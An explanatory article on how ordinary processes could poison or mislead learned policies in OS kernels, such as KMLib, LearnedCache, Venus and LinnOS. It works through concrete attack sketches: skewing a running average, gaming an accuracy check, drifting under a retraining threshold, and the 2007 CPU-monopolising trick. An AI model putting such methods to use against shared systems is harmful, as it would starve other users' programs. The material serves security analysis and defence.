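# How User-Supplied Data Can Mislead Machine-Learning Models Inside an Operating System Kernel

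## What does a learned model in a kernel do, and where does its data come from?

The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system. It shares processor time, memory and devices among processes, which are running programs. Programmers wrote most of its rules by hand. Researchers have tried replacing some of those rules with small machine-learning models that estimate, for example, whether a disk request will be slow or whether a program will soon need a piece of data again. These models get their data from the behaviour of the processes the kernel manages, and anyone who can run a process on the machine controls part of that behaviour. A malicious program might therefore push the kernel towards decisions that favour it or harm other programs. There is little direct evidence of how well this works, and some of it comes from systems that only resemble kernels.

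### Hand-written rules and learned ones

A kernel constantly makes small decisions that involve guesses about the future. Its scheduler picks which process runs next on each processor core, and its I/O scheduler orders the requests that processes send to disks. Its memory manager keeps copies of file data in a fast store, the page cache, and must evict some pages (blocks of usually 4,096 bytes) when the cache fills up. The best page to evict is the one whose next use is furthest in the future, but the kernel cannot determine in advance which page that is.

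Kernels rely on heuristics, simple rules that usually give a good enough answer, because the exact solution to many of their problems would take far too long to compute. The classic heuristic for memory is "least recently used", which evicts the page that has gone unused the longest. Linux approximates it with two lists of pages, one active and one inactive, and a newer variant sorts pages into several generations by how recently a process used them, as *Polymorph* (2026) explains. Fingler, Tarte and colleagues (2023) add in *Towards a Machine Learning-Assisted Kernel with LAKE* that kernel heuristics are designed for the average case, so a server that mostly moves data and a server that mostly calculates run the same rules if they run the same kernel version.

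Simple rules can hurt performance. *LearnedCache* (Qi, 2026) replayed a recorded workload from Twitter's caches and compared simple Linux eviction rules with an ideal policy that knows all future requests. The share of requests served from memory was up to about 40 percentage points lower under the simple rules. No real policy can close the whole gap, since none can see the future, but there is clearly room for improvement. The rules are also old. *LDOS*, an article by a research team on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional society for operating systems, traces the current Linux processor scheduler to an algorithm from 1995 and the default network congestion control to a method that Linux adopted twenty years ago. Many settings are constants in the code. The Linux developer Andrew Morton called these "magic numbers" disappointing, a remark that *ML-native Dataplane Operating Systems* (Choi,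 Bonde and colleagues, 2025) cites in arguing for automatic tuning.

A learned policy is a kernel decision rule whose parameters come from data instead of from a programmer. Its inputs, called features, are measured quantities such as the length of a queue or the time since a page was last read. Training fits the parameters to examples, and inference uses the fitted model to make a prediction. In offline training, engineers fit the model to recorded data before deploying it with fixed parameters. In online learning, the model keeps updating while the machine runs, using data from whatever is running on it.

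Kernel code runs in kernel space, with full access to memory and hardware. Other code runs in user space, where a process can reach only its own memory and must go through the kernel for anything else. A process without administrator rights cannot edit the kernel's model, so it can affect the model only through behavior that the kernel measures.

### KMLib, from disk request to decision

Akgun, Aydin and Zadok (2020) wrote *KMLib*, a machine-learning library that runs inside the Linux kernel. It is dated now, but small enough to follow from end to end. They tried it on mq-deadline, an I/O scheduler that attaches a deadline to each disk request. They added a linear regression model to a copy of that scheduler to predict which requests would miss their deadlines.

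When a process asks to read or write, its request enters the scheduler's queue, and at that moment the kernel runs inference. The model takes two features: the block number, which is the position of the data on the disk, and the type of operation. In the standard form of linear regression the prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where x₁ and x₂ are the features, w₁ and w₂ their learned weights, b a learned constant, and ŷ the predicted time at which the request will be issued to the disk. The scheduler compares ŷ with a threshold. If the request looks too late, the scheduler rejects it at once instead of letting it wait.

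The scheduler trains the model online, as it dispatches requests from the queue. It collects pairs of features and outcomes and runs training steps on them. The weights start at random values, so everything the model learns comes from requests that processes have made on that machine.

KMLib holds collected samples in a circular buffer until the trainer processes them. This is a fixed block of memory that the kernel fills to the end and then refills from the beginning. The buffer is lock-free, meaning that the code adding samples and the code reading them need not take turns holding a lock. Its adjustable size caps memory use, but the buffer can fill faster than the trainer empties it. In blocking mode, new samples then wait until there is room, so the trainer processes every sample but the kernel may slow down. In dropping mode, new samples overwrite unprocessed ones, which avoids delaying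 the kernel but loses training data and can hurt the model's quality.

The published design sets no limit on each process's share of the buffer. If two processes share the buffer and one issues nine times as many requests as the other, roughly nine in ten samples will describe the busier process.

The library trains models in separate threads so that disk requests need not wait for training, and the user sets how many threads do training and how many do inference. The library has two deployment modes. In kernel mode, both training and inference run in kernel space. In shared mode, the kernel collects samples in a buffer it shares with a user-space program, user-space threads train on them, and inference stays in the kernel. Inference is hard to move to user space because some kernel tasks must finish in under a microsecond, and switching to user space and back would take too long. Training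 is much easier to debug in user space, but the training threads can empty the buffer only when the scheduler gives them processor time.

Linux does not normally allow floating-point operations in kernel code, so KMLib has to turn on the processor's floating-point unit before its calculations and turn it off afterward. If the kernel switches tasks while the unit is on, it must save extra state.

A model that is still learning, or that faces a new workload, may predict badly. For simple problems Akgun and colleagues propose a rule for when to use it at all. Take the last *k* batches of samples and find the most frequent label in them. The kernel performs inference only if

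accuracy over the last *k* batches ≥ share of the most frequent label + *p*,

where *p* is a margin that the user sets. Suppose 70% of recent requests met their deadlines. A rule that always predicts "on time" would then be right 70% of the time, and with a margin of five points the model must reach 75% before the kernel acts on its predictions. It is a sensible test of whether the model has learned anything. Both sides of the inequality, though, come from the same recent requests as the training data.

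The prototype predicted with 74.62% accuracy whether a request would miss its deadline, and it cut overall I/O latency by 8%. The kernel module took 804 KB of memory and the user-space library 96 KB. These results are encouraging, but the test was very narrow. It ran one synthetic workload of random reads and writes, with four threads and one gigabyte of data, in an emulator that slowed the disk artificially. Akgun and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other workloads or to physical machines. They also do not report how often requests missed their deadlines, so the accuracy figure does not show how much better the model did than always guessing the same outcome.

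### Features as traces of process behaviour

Both of KMLib's features describe something a process did. The process controlled whether it read or wrote and which part of which file it accessed, and that location determined the block number. Newer systems use richer features, but these also describe what processes did.

LearnedCache, Qi's system from May 2026, runs a model in a live Linux kernel to decide which pages to evict. It uses nine features. Several are intervals: the time since a page was last accessed at the moment of eviction, and the gaps between the latest accesses to the page and to its file. Another is the distance within the file from the previous access, and another is the size of the file. The last two measure how often processes have recently used the page and the file. Each rests on a score *S* that changes at every access according to

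S ← S · 2^(−Δt/T) + 1,

where Δt is the time since the previous access and T is one second. The score halves for each second of neglect and gains one point per access. A page that some process reads exactly once a second settles at a score of 2, and a page that nobody reads fades towards zero. A process can thus raise the score of a page simply by reading it.

To score a page, LearnedCache sorts the value of each of nine features into one of at most ten ranges, looks up the weight that training assigned to that range, and adds up the nine weights. One of Qi's two policies moves a page back to the front of the queue if its score exceeds a threshold and removes it from memory if the score is below. The other policy examines a larger group of candidates and removes those with the lowest scores.

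In storage, user processes influence the model's data less directly. LAKE, built by Fingler and colleagues, includes a disk-latency predictor taken from an earlier system, LinnOS. The predictor's inputs are the number of requests pending on the device and how long the last few requests took. The published code tracks both per device, updating the pending count whenever any request is issued or completed and recording how long each completed request took. No input identifies the process that made a request, so the prediction for one process's request depends on how the disk has recently handled requests from all processes. A process can therefore change the model's inputs for another process's requests by keeping the device busy, without touching the other's files.

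Almost all the features in these lists record what some process read, wrote, ran or waited for, but a few have other sources. A learned load balancer for Linux, which decides whether to move a process to another core, used fifteen inputs, including the memory node's number, which describes the hardware. Disk latency depends partly on the device's internal maintenance, though it also changes when processes send more work.

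Hand-written heuristics depend on such traces too. Under "least recently used", a process that keeps rereading its pages will keep them in memory. But a programmer fixes the rule in a conventional kernel, whereas a learned policy's rule is itself shaped by earlier behaviour. With offline training, that influence ends when the engineers stop recording, at least until they retrain the model, while with online learning it continues as long as the machine runs. A programmer can also read a heuristic and work out how a strange input will affect it. Doing the same for a learned model is feasible with nine small weight tables but much harder with a neural network.

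### Research systems in 2025 and 2026

The time models take to run shaped the first wave of this research. The LAKE project, which has since ended, set out to give kernel code access to graphics processors because models were slow on ordinary processors. Fingler and colleagues adapted five kernel uses of machine learning: predicting disk latency, finding the most heavily used memory pages, balancing load between cores, fetching file data ahead of time, and detecting malware. One disk prediction took around 15 microseconds on the main processor, so eight in a row would take about 120. Waiting 28 microseconds for eight requests to accumulate and sending them together to the graphics processor took 86 microseconds in total.

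Fingler and colleagues also found that workloads modelled on those of the original LinnOS experiments no longer stressed newer, faster drives. Under these workloads, running the neural network made average read latency higher than it was without the model. The model helped only under a heavier, mixed load. They concluded that a kernel would probably need a way to turn the model off when it did not help.

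LearnedCache avoids most of the overhead by using a tiny model. Qi trains one model per workload, offline, from a log of an earlier run, and then loads the weights into the kernel. Throughput rose by up to 44% over the standard Linux policies. The learned policy beat the newest Linux eviction rule on three of five recorded Twitter workloads and lost on the other two. On one simple, read-heavy database test, the overhead outweighed the benefit. Each model was tested on the same workload it was trained on, so it remains unknown how well it copes when behaviour changes.

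The most ambitious current effort is LDOS (Learning Directed Operating System), a project of four American universities funded by the National Science Foundation. Its team wants to build an operating system around learned policies from the start. In the design that SIGOPS published, engineers train policies offline on partly synthetic data about workloads and their environment, then install them in the kernel without a restart. The system monitors whether the policies meet applications' needs and, if they do not, retrains them offline and replaces them. The team warns that a wrong decision deep inside a kernel can be catastrophic and hard to detect, whereas users can often spot a chatbot's wrong answer. The clean-slate kernel is still a goal, supported so far by studies of individual components.

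If the data used to retrain a model offline includes recordings from machines in use, the behaviour of processes on those machines still reaches the model, but later and in batches. Choi and colleagues explicitly include this loop in their design, which adjusts system parameters online, at intervals of microseconds, and also feeds the data it gathers into offline training. Their prototype extends Demikernel, a system that handles network traffic outside the kernel for speed, so it is closely related to a kernel policy but is not one. Its model is a single decision tree that sets one parameter, the number of network packets to fetch at a time.

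### What is deployed

The interface through which a learned policy could be loaded is the part that has reached production. Linux's eBPF mechanism lets administrators load custom code into a running kernel after an automatic verifier has checked it for unsafe operations. sched_ext, an interface for replacing the processor scheduler, is built on eBPF. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, an administrator can switch such a scheduler on and off at any time, and the kernel restores its default scheduling if it detects an error or if a task that is ready to run stalls. *How Google uses eBPF to boost RPC performance at scale* (Sandle, 2026) reports that Google runs custom schedulers this way, first through its own framework, ghOSt, and now through sched_ext. These schedulers are tailored to particular applications, but they are not necessarily learned, since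 an engineer can write a tailored rule by hand.

*Cache is King* (Zussman, Zarkadas and colleagues, 2025) introduced cache_ext, then called cachebpf, which lets each application supply its own eviction policy for the page cache. Throughput rose by up to 70% in the paper's tests. LearnedCache runs on cache_ext. Unlike sched_ext, cache_ext still needs a modified kernel, so it remains a research system. The LDOS team also objects that sched_ext and cache_ext each open up only one subsystem, and that Linux has no general way to replace an arbitrary policy. Either interface can run a conventional rule, a trained model or code written by a language model.

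On 6 February 2026 the IBM engineer Viacheslav Dubeyko posted patches to the kernel mailing list proposing a machine-learning library for mainline Linux, the version from which distributions build their kernels. In the patch series, *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026), the model runs in user space, and a small proxy in the kernel passes data out and recommendations back. The proxy has four modes. In emergency mode the kernel ignores the model. In learning mode it tries the model's recommendations on some operations to assess the model's maturity, in collaboration mode it follows them half the time, and in recommendation mode it relies on them because the results have beaten the human-written algorithm. The model can keep learning throughout, using the kernel's feedback on how well each recommendation worked. Dubeyko's March paper (2026), also titled *Machine Learning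 (ML) library in Linux kernel*, gives the reasons for keeping the model outside the kernel: the kernel lacks direct floating-point arithmetic, models stripped of it lose accuracy, and training in the kernel could slow the whole machine.

Kernel developers were not persuaded. In a mailing-list reply, Jonathan Corbet (2026) asked for documentation and, more importantly, for a real user of the library. Dubeyko (2026) replied that the only user so far was a test driver that generated random numbers, and planned to try the library next on file-system clean-up and memory monitoring. Jan Kara doubted that a general interface for handing kernel decisions to user space was wise, citing deadlocks and security problems with earlier interfaces. In a reply to Kara, Chris Mason (2026) thought that eBPF already offered 99% of what the proposal sought, and wanted to see a specific case in which a model made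 better decisions than the existing kernel. The patches were an experiment to gather comments and did not seek inclusion in the kernel, according to Linuxiac's *New Proposal Explores Machine Learning Assistance for Linux Kernel Behavior*.

There is no public evidence that any mainstream operating system ships a learned policy, meaning a decision rule fitted to data, in its kernel. Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) lists its headline changes as faster file systems, better memory management for graphics cards, more flexible processor scheduling and a new kind of file-system sandboxing, with no mention of a learned policy among them. Large companies run modified kernels that they describe only in part, so a private deployment is possible. KMLib, LAKE and LearnedCache are research prototypes, and their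 developers chose which workloads to run.

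## How can an ordinary process change what the model learns or predicts?

### A concern since 2019

*"Learned" Operating Systems* (2019), by Yiying Zhang and Yutong Huang, was an early argument for using machine-learning models in the kernel. Zhang and Huang warned that an attacker could train the model that manages memory to keep evicting other applications' pages. Those applications would then spend their time waiting for the disk, which would make this a denial-of-service attack, one that keeps others from working. They described the attack but did not carry it out.

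Mohammadi Safarzadeh and Ghasr Loghmani (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Low-Level Realm*, a survey of machine learning in operating systems, that a learned model lets outside data into the kernel, which is otherwise isolated and tightly controlled. This gives malicious users a reason to supply data that misleads the model. The survey mentions a separate model for each application as a possible remedy but, following Zhang and Huang, adds that side channels would remain a worry. A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing, from which one process infers what another is doing.

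The survey gives one concrete case, a 2005 Linux experiment in which Negi and Kumar used a decision tree outside the kernel to predict how long a turn on the processor each program should get. A new system call, which is a request from a process to the kernel, passed that number to the scheduler. A malicious process could use the same call to ask for the longest possible turn. This flaw was in the interface, so an attacker could exploit it without misleading the model. Mohammadi Safarzadeh and Ghasr Loghmani suggest that putting the whole model inside the kernel, as KMLib does, can eliminate this threat. That would fix the flaw, but KMLib still learns from requests that processes control.

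Also in 2021, Qiu, Liu and colleagues, in *Toward Reconfigurable Kernel Datapaths with Learned Optimizations*, proposed a verifier that would examine learned policies before the kernel loaded them. They assumed that trusted users or administrators would install the policies, but still listed adversarial manipulation of opaque models as a concern for the verifier. They tested their prototype's speed and accuracy but not its security. By 2025 adversarial manipulation had become a standard reason to distrust learned kernels. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in one sentence, without a demonstration, that an adversarial application could cause a model to make bad decisions that slow down benign workloads.

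### Why learned systems are exposed

The fullest analysis of the problem comes from database research. In *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2025), Schuster, Zhou and colleagues compare learned components with the conventional ones they replace to find weaknesses that the learning adds. An earlier preprint, *Learned Systems Security* (2022), covered learned systems in general, including job scheduling and prefetching (fetching data before a program requests it). The published version and its supporting exploits cover only databases. Applying the framework to kernels is reasonable, but it relies on analogy.

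In this framework, a learned component becomes vulnerable for two reasons. One is added information flow, where data from one user reaches decisions about another by a path that the conventional system lacks. Only the added paths count, because processes already affect each other in ordinary kernels. Qiu and colleagues point out that the Linux page cache can leak which pages other programs have used. Under the "least recently used" policy, a process that reads many files pushes other pages towards eviction, but the effect fades as the cache turns over. If a model learns online from the same reads, they change its weights, which then apply to pages the process never touched, including those of programs that start later.

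The other reason is weak worst-case robustness. Training makes a model perform well on average over its examples but guarantees little about how it handles unusual ones. Saxena and colleagues add that it is hard to account for every bad system state in the quantity that training minimises.

*No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2025) provides an example from a real Linux kernel, though nobody set it up as an attack on the model. It presents Venus, a learned processor scheduler for machines that keep a detailed security log. Venus holds back programs that generate logged events faster than the logging software can save them. One trial version, which used only features of the program being scheduled, kept the log complete under its training load of 50 concurrent file-searching workers but lost 55% of the events with 288 workers. The finished version, which also used the state of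 the logging system, lost none. An ordinary user can start 288 workers, so behaviour far outside the training data need not be hard to produce.

Schuster and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack. In poisoning, the attacker supplies data that changes what the model learns. With adversarial inputs, the attacker finds behaviour that makes the unchanged model predict wrongly. In data leakage, the attacker uses the system's responses to infer something the model has learned about a victim. They consider leakage inherent in any system where several parties share a learned component. A kernel model that never learns from live processes can't be poisoned by them, but an adversarial input can still make it predict wrongly.

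### An attacker with no direct access

The attacker in this setting can run ordinary processes on the machine, and so can create files, choose what to read and write, decide when a program sleeps, and time its operations. Without administrator rights, the attacker can neither read nor change the model's weights in kernel memory. Schuster and colleagues describe this as a level of indirection that attackers of most other machine-learning systems do not face.

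A process cannot read a kernel model's output directly, as someone attacking an image classifier often can, but it can often infer the model's decisions from their effects. KMLib rejects a disk request that it predicts will be late, and the process that made the request can notice. A page still in memory arrives much faster than one from disk, so a program with a timer can often tell whether the kernel has evicted a page. An attacker can also test an attack on another machine first. Linux is open source, Mao and colleagues have published the code of Venus, and attackers could get the weights from any kernel that a vendor shipped with fixed weights. Such testing helps less against a model that has learned online on one busy machine, since no other machine has the same weights.

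A more serious obstacle is that the attacker can set features only through a program's behaviour, which uses resources, and changing one feature tends to change others. Venus uses eleven features, of which seven describe the task and four describe its events and the state of the logging system. To make a program look like a heavy producer of log events, the attacker must have it make very many system calls, which also changes its running time and fills the shared log buffer.

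Mao and colleagues argue that misleading Venus would be difficult, partly because of this obstacle. They write that an attacker would need to see the state of the whole logging system and predict the scheduler's decisions to evade the model. That makes an attack harder, but I/O-heavy programs can create much of the shared state themselves, and an attacker may be able to use trial and error with a timer instead of prediction. Their experiments included very heavy loads and deliberately unfavourable queue settings, but no program that searched for behaviour the network would misjudge.

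The strongest of the limits concerns outcomes. The kernel measures for itself how long a request took or whether a page was used again. In training, Venus receives a reward made up of two such measurements:

reward = −(events dropped ÷ events generated) + C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂ + 1),

where C₁ is the number of idle processor slices before the task's current turn and C₂ the number before its next one. The first term punishes gaps in the log and the second rewards a drop in idle time. A process cannot report a false value for either, so the attacker cannot attach wrong labels to examples, as poisoners of other learning systems often do.

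A process can cause a bad outcome, such as a slow request, without falsifying any data. If an attacker designs a request to take 20 milliseconds, the measurement is correct, so a search for falsified data will find nothing. Poisoned training data in a kernel would mostly consist of accurate observations that poorly represent normal use.

### How behaviour becomes data

A user can influence a model most easily through attributes they set themselves. Negi and Kumar's decision tree used the size of a program and of its internal tables, which anyone building the program can pad. LearnedCache uses the size of a file, and on Linux a user can create a file with a nominal size of many gigabytes that takes up almost no disk space. We don't know whether inflating these sizes would be enough to change either model's decisions, since a model may give the attribute little weight.

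Manipulating a model through request patterns takes a program more effort but gives it more control. Qiu and colleagues built a prefetcher in the Linux kernel that records which pages each process accesses and trains a small decision tree on those accesses. A program could read pages in a regular pattern until the tree had learned it, then break the pattern so that the kernel fetched useless pages. This design would limit the damage. The kernel trains on each process's own accesses, so the program would mainly worsen predictions about itself, although the useless pages would still take up memory and disk time that other processes need. The kernel also trains a new tree for each time window and discards the old one, so a mistrained tree is soon replaced.

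Timing gives a process control over when the kernel sees its behaviour as well as what it sees. Venus provides an example that Mao and colleagues did not test. To save computation, its neural network makes a new decision about a task only if the task's behaviour has changed enough. The scheduler skips the network when

|1 − f_previous ÷ f_current| < 0.25

holds both for the average number of log events and for the average number of times the task voluntarily gave up the processor. A value can rise by almost a third between two checks without breaking this rule. Suppose a program raises its event count by 30% each time and keeps the other number steady. After ten steps the count is nearly fourteen times as high. If the scheduler always compares with the step just before, as the published formula has it, the network would not have reconsidered the program once. A scheduler that compared with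 the behaviour at the last actual decision would catch the drift.

A process can change the measurements that the kernel takes for other processes by competing with them for the same resources. One example is LinnOS, the disk-latency predictor that LAKE reuses. Its latency history covers only the last four completed requests, according to Mohammadi Safarzadeh and Ghasr Loghmani. If an attacker's four slow requests finish just before a victim's request arrives, they make up the entire history. A prediction of "slow" may well be correct while the attacker keeps the disk busy, but the model is more likely to be wrong if the load stops suddenly, because the history still reflects a busy disk.

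Mao and colleagues measured a related effect on Linux. The database Redis received a 56% or 98% smaller share of the processor under the learned scheduler Venus than under the default scheduler, depending on which of two log-heavy programs ran in the background. Redis also strained the log, and Venus was protecting it as intended. The experiment therefore shows that background load can greatly change the processor share a learned scheduler gives another program, but not that anyone misled the model.

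Finally, a process may be able to trigger retraining. Saxena and colleagues propose guardrails, which are run-time checks on a learned policy paired with corrective actions. One check compares the range and quartiles of current inputs with those of the training data. If unusual inputs persist, the system can retrain the model on newer data. Saxena and colleagues warn that malicious processes could trigger frequent retraining, and that the mechanism needs protection. An attacker could gain because retraining takes up resources, and because the newer data may consist largely of the unusual behaviour that set off the check.

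### Poisoning a running average

A small calculation shows how much the attacker's share of the data matters. It is an illustration, not a measurement from any kernel. Suppose the kernel keeps a running estimate *w* of how long a disk request takes, and after each new observation *x* it updates the estimate by

w ← w + r(x − w),

where *r* is a small learning rate, such as 0.01. Each observation pulls the estimate 1% of the way towards itself.

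Let a share *f* of the observations come from an attacker whose requests take *a* milliseconds, while all others take *v* milliseconds. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward pulls balance:

(1 − f)(v − w) + f(a − w) = 0,

which gives

w = (1 − f)v + fa.

With v = 2, a = 20 and f = 0.3, the kernel's estimate for a typical request settles near 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 milliseconds, more than three times as long as honest requests take. If the attacker floods the sample buffer and supplies 90% of the observations, the estimate settles near 18.2 milliseconds.

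If other processes make 70 requests a second, the attacker needs to make 30 a second to account for 30% of all requests, but 630 a second to account for 90%. Limiting how many requests one user may issue would therefore help. A buffer like KMLib's in dropping mode makes flooding easier, because a burst of requests just before the trainer reads the buffer can overwrite other processes' samples.

Extreme values can replace volume. Suppose the kernel treats the disk as slow once *w* passes 5 milliseconds. The attacker then needs a share of at least

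f = (5 − v) ÷ (a − v).

That is about 17% with 20-millisecond requests, but only 1.5% with 200-millisecond requests. The kernel measures how long requests take, so the attacker must actually produce requests this slow, which may be difficult on a fast drive.

The learning rate affects how quickly the estimate reaches its eventual average and how much it fluctuates, but not the average itself. At r = 0.01, the estimate covers half the distance in 69 observations. It recovers at the same speed when the attacker stops, so the attacker must keep poisoning a model of this kind to maintain the effect. The calculation also holds *v* constant, but in practice the attacker's load would probably slow everyone's requests, making part of the higher estimate accurate.

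A real model has features that may separate the attacker's requests from everyone else's. In a decision tree, or in tables of weights like LearnedCache's, a sample mostly affects predictions for inputs whose feature values fall in some of the same ranges, so the attacker would have to send requests that resemble the victim's. Linear regression offers less protection because all samples help to fit one line, so a cluster of slow requests at one end of the disk can change the predictions for the other end. KMLib used linear regression, and neither of its features identified the process making the request.

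### Passing or tripping an accuracy check

KMLib's proposed check turns on the model only if the model's recent accuracy exceeds the share of the most common outcome by a set margin. An attacker who contributes to the recent samples can influence both numbers. The figures below are again invented for illustration and assume a margin of five percentage points.

Suppose other processes have made 100 recent requests, of which 70 were on time, and the model predicted 68 of the 100 correctly. A rule that always predicts "on time" would have been right about 70, so the check keeps the model switched off. The attacker then adds eight requests that really are late and that the model correctly predicts will be late. The rule is now right about 70 of 108 requests, or 64.8%, and the model about 76 of 108, or 70.4%. The model leads by 5.6 points, so the kernel switches it on, even though it still does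 slightly worse than the rule on the other processes' requests.

An attacker can also get a good model switched off without causing any wrong predictions. Suppose the model is right about 85 of the same 100 requests, which is 15 points above the share that were on time. The attacker then sends 300 quick, ordinary reads, all of them on time and all predicted correctly. Accuracy rises to 385 out of 400, or 96.25%. But 370 of the 400 requests were on time, so the model now needs 97.5% to stay in use, and it fails. With *n* such reads, the lead shrinks to 15 ÷ (100 + *n*), and any *n* above 200 is enough to disable the model.

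Easy requests cannot push a model's accuracy below a fixed threshold, but they can hide its failures. Saxena and colleagues give accuracy above 90% over a time window as an example of a property to check. If a model is right about only 68 of 100 requests from other processes but all 300 of the attacker's, its overall accuracy is 92%, which meets that requirement. Qiu and colleagues suggest making a prefetcher more cautious when its accuracy falls below a threshold. To slow the system down this way, an attacker would have to cause actual errors.

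Both tricks depend on pooling samples from processes that do not trust each other. They also assume that the attacker can predict fairly well which requests the model will get right. Nobody has tried either trick on KMLib.

### Online learning and offline training compared

Whether these routes lead to poisoning or only to adversarial inputs depends on when the model learns. The table applies to models that engineers train offline on recordings from trusted machines.

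| Route | Online learning | Offline training with fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Declared attributes | A misleading size or type can distort predictions and teach the model a false association | It can distort predictions only |
| Request patterns | A process can teach the model a pattern and then break it | A process can exploit only patterns that the model already expects |
| Timing | A burst can dominate the latest training samples | A burst can change the inputs but not the weights |
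| Contention | It distorts other processes' inputs and the outcomes from which the model learns | It distorts other processes' inputs |
| Deliberate retraining | The attacker does not need it, because training never stops | It can bring the attacker's data into the next version |

Offline training is the safer choice against poisoning. Mao and colleagues trained Venus during a trusted preparation period, while the machine ran ordinary work such as programming and web browsing with regular bursts of heavier load. Training took about 80 minutes on average, after which they froze the weights. They argue that an attacker would need control over this training environment to poison the model, which is convincing for a frozen model. But offline training requires a period when no hostile program is running. An administrator can arrange that on a new server, but it is harder on a machine that strangers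 already share, especially if the model needs retraining every time the workload changes.

If a model's weights are frozen, an attacker who finds a behaviour that misleads it can keep using that behaviour until somebody installs a new version, and the same behaviour may work on every machine with those weights. A model that learns online might correct the mistake after enough bad outcomes.

Newer designs mostly don't learn from processes as they run. Saxena and colleagues envision offline training, which LearnedCache already uses. For such systems, adversarial inputs and contaminated retraining data matter more than the running average described above. But the field has not settled on fixed models. Dubeyko wants the planned trials of the Linux library to use "self-learning" models, whose data would come from what running programs do.

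## What can a misled model do to CPU scheduling?

A scheduler has to divide processor time fairly and make sure that no process that is ready to run starves, meaning that it never gets a turn. *Machine Learning for Load Balancing in the Linux Kernel* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS), which became the Linux default in 2007, does both. CFS keeps a running total of the processor time each task has used and always picks the task with the lowest total. A waiting task's total stays the same while the others grow, so it eventually becomes the lowest and the task runs. Tasks of equal priority get equal shares of the processor. The totals of high-priority tasks grow more slowly, so these tasks get more time.

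A misled scheduling model could give an attacker more than a fair share, or give a victim less. Neither harm requires machine learning, though.

### Gaming a scheduler that has no model

*Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) showed that an ordinary process could take almost any share of the processor. Most operating systems at the time measured processor use by sampling. A hardware clock interrupted the processor at regular intervals, every 4 milliseconds on the Linux machine in the experiment, and the kernel attributed the whole interval to whichever process was running at that moment. For normal programs the errors average out, because a program that runs a quarter of the time is running at about a quarter of the interrupts.

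The attacking process avoided running during timer interrupts. It requested a sleep of zero length, which in practice lasted until just after the next interrupt. It then worked for 3.2 milliseconds, timing itself with the processor's cycle counter, and went back to sleep. The kernel charged the full 4 milliseconds to whichever other process was running when the next interrupt came. The attacker therefore appeared to use no processor time, and because the scheduler favoured processes that had used little, it ran first whenever it woke.

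When the attacking process was set to take 80% of the processor, it got 80.27% and a competing process got 19.72%. The monitoring tool *top* listed the attacker at 0% and the competitor at 99.3%, so an administrator would probably have blamed the wrong process. Adding more competitors did not reduce the attacker's share. The attack worked on six of the seven combinations of operating system and scheduler that the researchers examined, including Windows XP and Solaris. Mac OS X was not vulnerable because it did not use regular interrupts. Matthew Green wrote on a NetBSD mailing list that July that he thought NetBSD was vulnerable too.

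Tsafrir and colleagues first made Linux measure processor time exactly, but the attacker still got 80.28% of it. Linux 2.6 also classified programs as interactive, as a film player is, by comparing how long they slept with how long they ran. It let interactive programs keep running after they had used up their allotted time. The attacker slept once every 4 milliseconds, so Linux classified it as interactive. The two processes got almost equal shares, 50.02% and 49.97%, only after the researchers removed this privilege.

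That test for interactive programs was a hand-written classifier of behaviour. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that no test of this kind is likely to work, because some interactive programs use the processor in exactly the same pattern as non-interactive ones. The argument also applies to learned policies, because two processes with identical feature values get identical predictions, however well the model was trained.

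A scheduler that uses a learned model is harder to repair. In 2007, the researchers could find the faulty rule by reading the code, and they disabled it by commenting out one line. Engineers can't fix a neural network that way, so they would have to retrain it or limit its decisions. Poisoning a shared model can also harm programs that start later.

Security teams do not usually treat an unfair share of the processor as an emergency. CIRCL's vulnerability record for the 2007 attack, *CVE-2007-3719*, gives it a severity of 2.1 out of 10, with a partial effect on availability and none on the secrecy or integrity of data. Red Hat rated it moderate.

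Current schedulers still infer urgency from behaviour. LAVD, a hand-written scheduler that runs on sched_ext, was originally meant for Windows games on Linux, and its developers are now extending it into a default scheduler for fleets of servers. *Evolving sched_ext* (Min and Guo, 2026) reports that LAVD judges a task's urgency mainly by how often the task wakes others and how often others wake it. Two cooperating processes could wake each other thousands of times a second to appear urgent, though how much CPU time they would gain depends on LAVD's other rules.

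### The special time slice

The early experiment that used a decision tree to set time slices created a simpler way to cheat. A time slice is the longest a program may run before another process gets a turn. In *Applying machine learning techniques to improve linux process scheduling*, Negi and Kishore Kumar (2005) changed the Linux 2.4 scheduler so that a program could have its own time slice. They wanted to shorten turnaround time, the time a program takes from start to finish.

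Researchers ran five processor-heavy programs with different time slices and recorded which slice let each program finish soonest, which produced 84 training examples, according to Mohammadi Safarzadeh and Ghasr Loghmani. One new system call passed the tree's prediction, called the "special time slice", to the kernel, and another restored the normal slice. Turnaround time fell by 1.4% to 5.8% because the kernel switched between processes less often.

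These figures cover only the program that received the special slice. Giving one process a longer turn makes the others wait longer, and the experiment did not measure this added wait.

Nor did anything stop a user from requesting the largest slice, as Negi and Kishore Kumar acknowledged. The Linux 2.4 scheduler worked in rounds. By default it gave each process 60 milliseconds per round, and it started a new round only when every process that was ready to run had used up its time. If an attacker has a slice of *s* milliseconds and competes with *n* ordinary processes that are always ready to run, then

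attacker's share = s ÷ (s + 60n).

With four competitors, a fair share is 20%. A hypothetical slice of 600 milliseconds would give the attacker 600 ÷ 840, or 71%. The others would still run once per round, so they would not starve, but each round would last 840 milliseconds instead of 300, long enough for a person to notice the delay in an interactive program.

One of the design's two separate weaknesses was a missing permission check. The conventional fix is to let only the prediction program make the call.

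That fix would not remove the other weakness. The tree relied mostly on program and table sizes, which an attacker could pad to match those of the training program with the longest slice. The trusted prediction program would then request that slice on the attacker's behalf. The tree was trained on only five programs, which provided little basis for distinguishing a padded program from an unpadded one. A cap on the slice would limit the damage from both weaknesses. With a cap of 120 milliseconds, the attacker in the example would get 120 ÷ 360, or 33%, of the CPU time.

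An attacker would gain much less from a long slice under CFS. CFS adds all the time a task runs to that task's total, so a long slice leads to a long wait.

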